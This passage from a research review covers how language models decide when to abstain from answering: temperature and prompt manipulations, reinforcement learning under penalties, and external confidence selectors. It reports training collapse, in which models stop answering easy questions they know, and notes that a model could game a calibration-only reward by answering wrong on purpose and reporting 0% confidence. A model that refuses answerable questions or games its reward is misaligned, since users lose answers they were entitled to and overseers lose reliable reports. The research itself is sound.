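In experiments on people, researchers often change the payoffs and check that the criterion moves while sensitivity stays the same. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether changing the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less probable words, has the same effect in language models. Three small models answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, with no option to abstain. Cacioli measured sensitivity by how well the average log-probability of an answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones.

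Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 changed both sensitivity and the criterion. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.81 and the criterion moved from −2.85 to −2.07. The models had not become more knowledgeable, and the accuracy of the base version of Llama fell from 59% to 34% over the same range. A higher temperature changes the answers and spreads out their probabilities, which can make right and wrong answers easier to separate. Temperature is therefore a poor substitute for a change in payoffs, and a shift in measured sensitivity doesn't always mean that a model has become better at judging its answers.

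*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used a manipulation closer to a stated incentive. Six small open models, each in a base and a further-trained version, classified German texts as written by a person or an AI. The prompt gave the share of AI texts as 20%, 50% or 80%. Raising this share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares, so the measured criterion couldn't move. The average change was 1.19 in the criterion and 0.14 in sensitivity.

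Swapping the order of "human" and "AI" in the question, which should have been irrelevant, also moved the criterion by 0.78 on average. Laubrock concludes that the criterion is a property of the model and the prompt together. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a similar pattern for refusals of unsafe requests, a different behaviour from abstention.

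Laubrock could also check whether the models adjusted by the right amount. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). For an ideal judge, raising the share of AI texts from 20% to 80% should raise the log-odds of "AI" for every text by

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77.

The base models moved by only 0.18 to 1.40. After further training, five of the six moved too far, by 3.67 to 10.93. The amount also depended on wording. The trained version of Gemma 3 4B moved by 10.65 when the sentence gave the AI share first and by 5.61 when it gave the human share first. Some of the overreaction came from the trained models giving more extreme log-odds in general.

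A penalty of L implies a threshold of L/(1 + L), which is ln L in log-odds, so raising L from 1 to 16 should raise the threshold by the same 2.77. But a higher share of AI texts makes "AI" more likely to be correct, so a sensible judge becomes more confident in that answer and can keep the same threshold. A higher penalty doesn't change the chance of being right, so the judge needs a higher threshold. Both appear as a change in criterion in signal detection analysis, so Laubrock's models could have responded to the stated share without being able to adjust to a penalty.

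## Training models under penalties for wrong answers

In most of the experiments so far, the penalty was only text in a prompt and did not change the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's answers to many questions, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. If wrong answers lose points, the trained model can be more cautious even when a prompt states no rule.

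Training under penalties for wrong answers could give a model a fixed threshold, or it could teach the model to adopt the threshold given in each prompt, including values it never met in training. Researchers can compare models trained under different penalties to see whether training can set a threshold. Testing whether a model can adopt a new one requires changing the prompt while keeping the model the same.

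### A separate model for each penalty

After finding that penalties in prompts had little effect, Mohamadi and colleagues put the penalty into training. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", −λ for a wrong answer and −λ/2 for a reply in the wrong format. The prompt tells the model that it may say "I don't know".

Researchers trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 80,000 logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. Each copy was trained with a different penalty for wrong answers, from 0 to 20. The copy trained without a penalty answered practically every puzzle and got 84% right. The copies trained with penalties of 1 and 2 abstained on 15% to 30% of the puzzles and got 95% and 97% of their answers right. With a penalty of 10, more than 99% of answers were right.

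The best copy depended on the scoring rule. When a wrong answer lost 20 points, the copy trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.56 points per puzzle, and the one trained without a penalty averaged −2.36. When wrong answers lost no points, the copy trained without a penalty did best.

The models trained with moderate penalties abstained on about 5% to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% to 95% of the harder ones. They could have done this by estimating their own chance of success, or by declining puzzles that looked complicated.

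The effect was weaker but still clear on MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, where the researchers trained the larger Qwen3.5-4B. Raising the training penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of all problems and raised abstention from almost zero to 34%. When both models are scored with a penalty of 10, the average score rises from about −0.25 points per problem to about +0.35. The researchers trained each model under only one penalty, so training did not reward it for reading the penalty from a prompt.

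The reward doesn't always have this much influence. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three open models with TruthRL, a method that gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. They set the reward for abstaining at −0.5, 0 or +0.5, which implies confidence thresholds for answering of 25%, 50% and 75%. In eight of nine combinations of model and question set, the share of questions answered differed by less than 5 percentage points between the three versions. In the ninth, Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, the model answered more questions when abstaining earned the most (45.5%) than when it earned the least (38.2%), the opposite of what the reward should encourage.

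The range of thresholds may explain part of the conflict, since the mathematics models covered thresholds from 0 to 91%. Models may also be moderately confident in only a few of their answers to factual questions, in which case raising the threshold from 25% to 75% would change few decisions about whether to answer.

### A single model that has to read the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model to handle every penalty on MATH. For each training problem they picked a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 at random and included it in the prompt. The model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate was only 8 percentage points higher at the highest penalty than at the lowest, compared with a difference of 34 points across the separately trained models.

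A model can earn a fairly good reward in this setup while ignoring the penalty stated in the prompt. Its expected reward then depends only on the average penalty, which is (0 + 1 + 2 + 5 + 10)/5 = 3.6 and implies a threshold of 78%. The researchers trained another model with a constant penalty of 3.6, and it did slightly better than the model that was told the penalty. They suggest that the changing penalty acted partly as noise during training.

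Wu, Liu and colleagues (a different group from the one that tested models with gambles) had even less success in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, drawing a new threshold between 0 and 100% for each problem. The prompt stated the threshold and the matching penalty in the wording that Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025, and the reward used the same penalty.

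In these preliminary runs of up to 60 training steps, the model's abstention rate hardly depended on the threshold in the prompt. The model made fewer errors as training went on, but it abstained on some questions at a threshold of 0, where it should always have answered. At a threshold of 100%, it still gave some wrong answers.

The distribution of training thresholds may have contributed to the caution at a threshold of 0. One training problem in ten had a threshold above 90%, and so a penalty above 9, and one in a hundred had a penalty above 99. With penalties this large, a model that ignored the threshold would do best to abstain on nearly everything. However, the training algorithm rescales rewards, so very large penalties had less influence than you would expect from their size.

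Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, ran the most informative control. They trained Qwen3-14B on factual questions with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90% in the prompt. At threshold τ, a right answer earned 1 − τ, a wrong one lost τ and abstaining earned 0, so answering had a positive expected reward only when the chance of being right was above τ. The control models were trained on the same prompts, but their rewards always used a threshold of 75%, so following the number in the prompt did not increase their reward.

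The table shows the share of 200 TriviaQA questions answered at six thresholds, three of which were not used in training. Figures for trained models are averages over three training runs. The last row shows results for a separate program that decides which of the original model's answers to release.

| Share of questions answered | 60% | 65% (untrained) | 75% | 85% (untrained) | 90% | 95% (untrained) |
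|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 78% | 79% | 78% | 77% | 76% | 75% |
| Reward follows the prompt | 30% | 31% | 30% | 29% | 27% | 25% |
| Reward fixed at 75% | 46% | 47% | 48% | 45% | 44% | 43% |
| External selector | 46% | 42% | 34% | 19% | 10% | 1% |

Training made the model much more cautious but hardly taught it to adjust to the threshold in the prompt. On the full test of 2,000 questions, raising the threshold from 65% to 85% lowered coverage by 2.0 percentage points when the training reward had followed the prompt and by 2.2 points when it had not. The small response to the prompt therefore doesn't show that the model learned from the changing reward. At a threshold of 95%, about a quarter of the answers were still wrong after training with the reward that followed the prompt.

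Terven and colleagues identify one obstacle to learning the threshold from these rewards. The algorithm sampled eight replies to each question and compared each reply's reward with the average of the others. At a threshold of 60%, a right answer earns 0.4 and a wrong one −0.6. At 90%, they earn 0.1 and −0.9. The difference is 1 point in both cases, so if all eight replies are answers, changing the threshold doesn't affect the comparison. The model can learn what the threshold means only from questions that it sometimes answers and sometimes abstains on. The researchers don't claim that this caused their results, which also varied a lot between training runs.

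### How training can end in constant abstention

With a penalty of 20, Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle model ended up abstaining on everything. With a penalty of 10, it declined 97% of even the easier puzzles about 80 steps into training, but 10% of them by step 300.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen to a model that knows many of the answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, and a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its training questions and a 20% chance on the rest. Answering averages 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on the easy questions and 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points on the hard ones, so a model that answers everything averages −0.8.

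The best policy is to answer only the easy half, which would average 0.3 points over all the questions. But early in training, the model may not distinguish easy questions from hard ones well enough. An update that makes it less likely to answer hard questions then also makes it less likely to answer easy ones. Since answering loses points overall, the updates make the model less likely to answer in general.

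This becomes hard to reverse because of how the model learns. Let P be the probability that it answers a question and v the internal score that determines P, so that P = σ(v). The effect of a small change in v on the expected reward is

P × (1 − P) × (average points for answering).

The factor P × (1 − P) is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.001 when P is 0.1%. A model that almost never answers an easy question almost never receives the points for answering it, so the reward hardly increases how often it answers.

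Developers usually add a KL penalty, a term that discourages the model from drifting away from its original behaviour. Che and colleagues show that this doesn't prevent the collapse, because the penalty's pull on v contains the same factor, P × (1 − P), and so fades together with the reward's pull. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −0.8 towards 0, so the training seems to be going well.

The collapse depends on three conditions. Answering everything must lose points on average, the model must be able to abstain during training, and the questions must share the internal signal that controls answering. If each question had its own independent score, the easy ones would recover. At the 84% accuracy of the puzzle model trained without a penalty, answering everything would lose points at penalties of 10 and 20 but not at 1 or 2. That fits the pattern in those experiments, though Mohamadi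 and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

A common training algorithm, GRPO, adds a different problem. It samples a group of replies to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each one, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a group of G replies contains one answer with reward r, and the rest are abstentions with reward 0. The answer's adjusted reward is

(r − r/G) ÷ (|r| × √(G − 1)/G) = +√(G − 1) if the answer is right, or −√(G − 1) if it is wrong.

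The size of r cancels out. With 16 replies, a right answer counts as +3.9 and a wrong one as −3.9, whether the intended penalty was 1 or 100. When answers are this rare, training in effect applies a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50%.

To test the collapse, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, using an algorithm without this rescaling. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering 500 easy questions that were not in the training set fell from about 100% to under 1% in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% right. As a control, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions only. The median then stayed at 100%, so the penalties on hard questions must have made the model stop answering easy ones.

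In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly, stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps and then largely recovered. Such a collapse can be temporary, but a developer could easily stop training before the model recovers.

These experiments may have made the collapse more likely than it is in practice. The researchers chose a mixture of questions on which answering everything would lose points, and the model had to decide with its first token whether to answer or refuse. They didn't test models that abstain in their own words.

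### Teaching the decision by example

Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on example responses, without rewards. These included responses to 2,276 TriviaQA questions at stated thresholds of 50% and 90%. If the model's recalibrated P(True) for its own answer was above the threshold, the example response was that answer; otherwise, it was "I don't know". Other examples taught the model to answer every question when the prompt stated no rule or told it never to abstain.

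The model answered 17% of questions at the untrained threshold of 30% and 31% at the stricter, trained threshold of 50%. If it had learned to compare its confidence with the stated threshold, it should have answered more at 30% than at 50%. It answered 4% of questions at 60%, 1% at 75% and none at 90%. At 75%, its score was no better than if it had abstained on every question.

The training data may be part of the cause. OLMo's confidence rarely exceeded 90%, so only 3.3% of the examples at that threshold contained an answer, which effectively taught the model to always abstain there. Only the examples at the other threshold had a real mixture of answers and abstentions.

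Moon also asked whether the model had learned to use its own knowledge when choosing which questions to decline. The model chose better than a simple rule based on features such as a question's topic and the popularity of its subject. But a model can beat such a rule by learning which questions are hard for language models in general, without learning which ones it can answer itself.

To check this, Moon trained another copy of OLMo on the same questions but used a different model's confidence to decide which examples contained answers. The number of answers at each threshold stayed the same. If the original version had learned to choose which questions to answer based on its own knowledge, it should have chosen better than this copy. It chose no better than the copy, and no better than a rule based on how often other models got each question right. Moon therefore calls what the original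 version learned a "difficulty prior" rather than self-knowledge.

The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B than on OLMo. At a 75% threshold, which wasn't used in training, Qwen's score rose from −0.054 to +0.088 points per question, where abstaining on everything earns 0. Training on examples based on Qwen's own confidence also led to better choices than training on examples based on another model's. About 29% of Qwen's examples at the 90% threshold contained answers, so its training set included more answers to learn from than OLMo's. This was one training run tested on 500 questions, but it suggests that OLMo's failure isn't a general limit of the method.

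### Keeping the threshold outside the model

Another approach is to train the model only to report its confidence, and let a separate program apply the threshold. After their attempt with prompted thresholds failed, Wu and colleagues had the model state a confidence p with each answer. They then averaged the scores that p would earn under every threshold from 0 to 100%, measured on a common scale. This gives a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one.

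If a model reports confidence p and its true chance of being right is q, its expected reward is 2pq − p². This is highest when p equals q, so the model can't gain by exaggerating. For example, a model with a 70% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.49 if it reports 70%, but only 0.45 if it reports 90%. The model doesn't need to be given a threshold.

On 100 very hard mathematics problems, this training made the model's stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, raising its AUROC from 0.72 to 0.90. Ordinary training that rewarded only right answers raised it to 0.79. The model also got slightly more problems right than after ordinary training. On SimpleQA, which was unrelated to its training, the AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70. But the model got only 6% of those questions right and was still much too confident, so a fixed threshold on its stated confidence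 would let through many errors.

Che and colleagues also recommend training the model to report its confidence, because it then answers throughout training and so can't learn to abstain every time. They point out that the reward must value right answers as well as honest confidence. If the score were only 1 minus the squared error in confidence, a model with a 30% chance of being right would average 1 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.79 by honestly reporting 30% confidence, but it could earn a full point by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting 0%.

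Training a model to state its confidence can also fail. When Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to report its recalibrated confidence, two of three runs produced a model that reported 29% for almost every answer. The external selector tested by Terven and colleagues avoids this problem because it doesn't change the answering model. Instead, a separately trained copy estimates whether each answer is right. Averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, the selector let through answers to 31% of the TriviaQA questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. The model whose reward had followed the prompt answered 28% of the questions, and 22% of its answers were wrong.

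A comparison like this mixes two abilities, choosing what to decline and answering correctly, because training under penalties can also improve the answers. Zhang and colleagues separated them by comparing methods that answered the same share of questions. Of the questions that the TruthRL models declined, the original models would have got 84.3% wrong. They also applied an external filter to the original models, based on semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. Of the questions that the filter declined, the original models would have got 84.6% wrong. The trained models were therefore no better than the filter at choosing what to decline, and their remaining advantage came from better answers.

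Zhang and colleagues trained models purely for accuracy, then filtered their answers by predicting correctness from the models' internal activations. This method had a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons when both answered the same share of questions, by 1.5 percentage points on average. The gain came from the reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. The other two models did slightly worse with the filter than with TruthRL.

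Training a model for a specific penalty can work better than applying an external threshold. On MATH, Mohamadi and colleagues compared their separately trained models with a single model that had learned to state its confidence, applying the threshold that matched each penalty to that confidence. The separately trained models scored higher at every penalty above zero, especially at large penalties. A developer who knows the penalty for an error in advance may therefore do better to train for it. If the penalty varies between users, an external threshold is more convenient because anyone can change it without retraining the model.

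Deciding when to abstain requires a reliable estimate of confidence for the questions being asked. Terven and colleagues' selector scored above zero on TriviaQA but slightly below zero on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, where abstaining on every question would have scored higher. For OLMo, Moon's external threshold of 75% scored below zero when calibrated on 100 labelled questions but above zero when calibrated on 200.

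### Thresholds and wordings absent from training

Moon later trained another version of OLMo on examples with thresholds of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Its coverage was much more orderly, falling from 64% at a threshold of 30% to 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. At each of four untrained thresholds, coverage lay between its values at the neighbouring trained thresholds. Reversals between thresholds fell from 14.6% of questions to 0.1%. At the untrained thresholds of 40% and 60%, the model scored better than it would have by always abstaining.

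This is the clearest sign in these studies that a model can learn to respond to thresholds it was not trained on. But all four of those thresholds lay between ones in the training data, and a model could produce the same pattern by learning to answer less often when the number is higher. Adding the extra thresholds also increased the number of training examples by 50%, and Moon trained this version only once.

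Moon had set a stricter test before this run. At an untrained threshold such as 60%, the model's decisions had to match an external threshold of 60% more closely than they matched external thresholds at the neighbouring trained values. The model failed at all four untrained thresholds, so it didn't reproduce the rule behind its training examples, although it could still have been following some other estimate of its own confidence.

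Changes in the prompt's wording caused larger failures. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the version trained on two thresholds went from answering 1% of questions at a threshold of 75% to answering 93% or 94%. The version trained on four thresholds also went back to answering 93%. The request is unrelated to confidence or the penalty for errors, so it should not have affected the decision to answer.

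The version trained on two thresholds also failed to apply the rule to payoffs. When Moon replaced the stated threshold with penalties of 1, 3 and 4 points for wrong answers, the model answered between 32% and 42% of the questions, and this share did not fall as the penalty grew. At a penalty of 3, it answered at least 32% of the questions, compared with 1% at the equivalent threshold of 75%.
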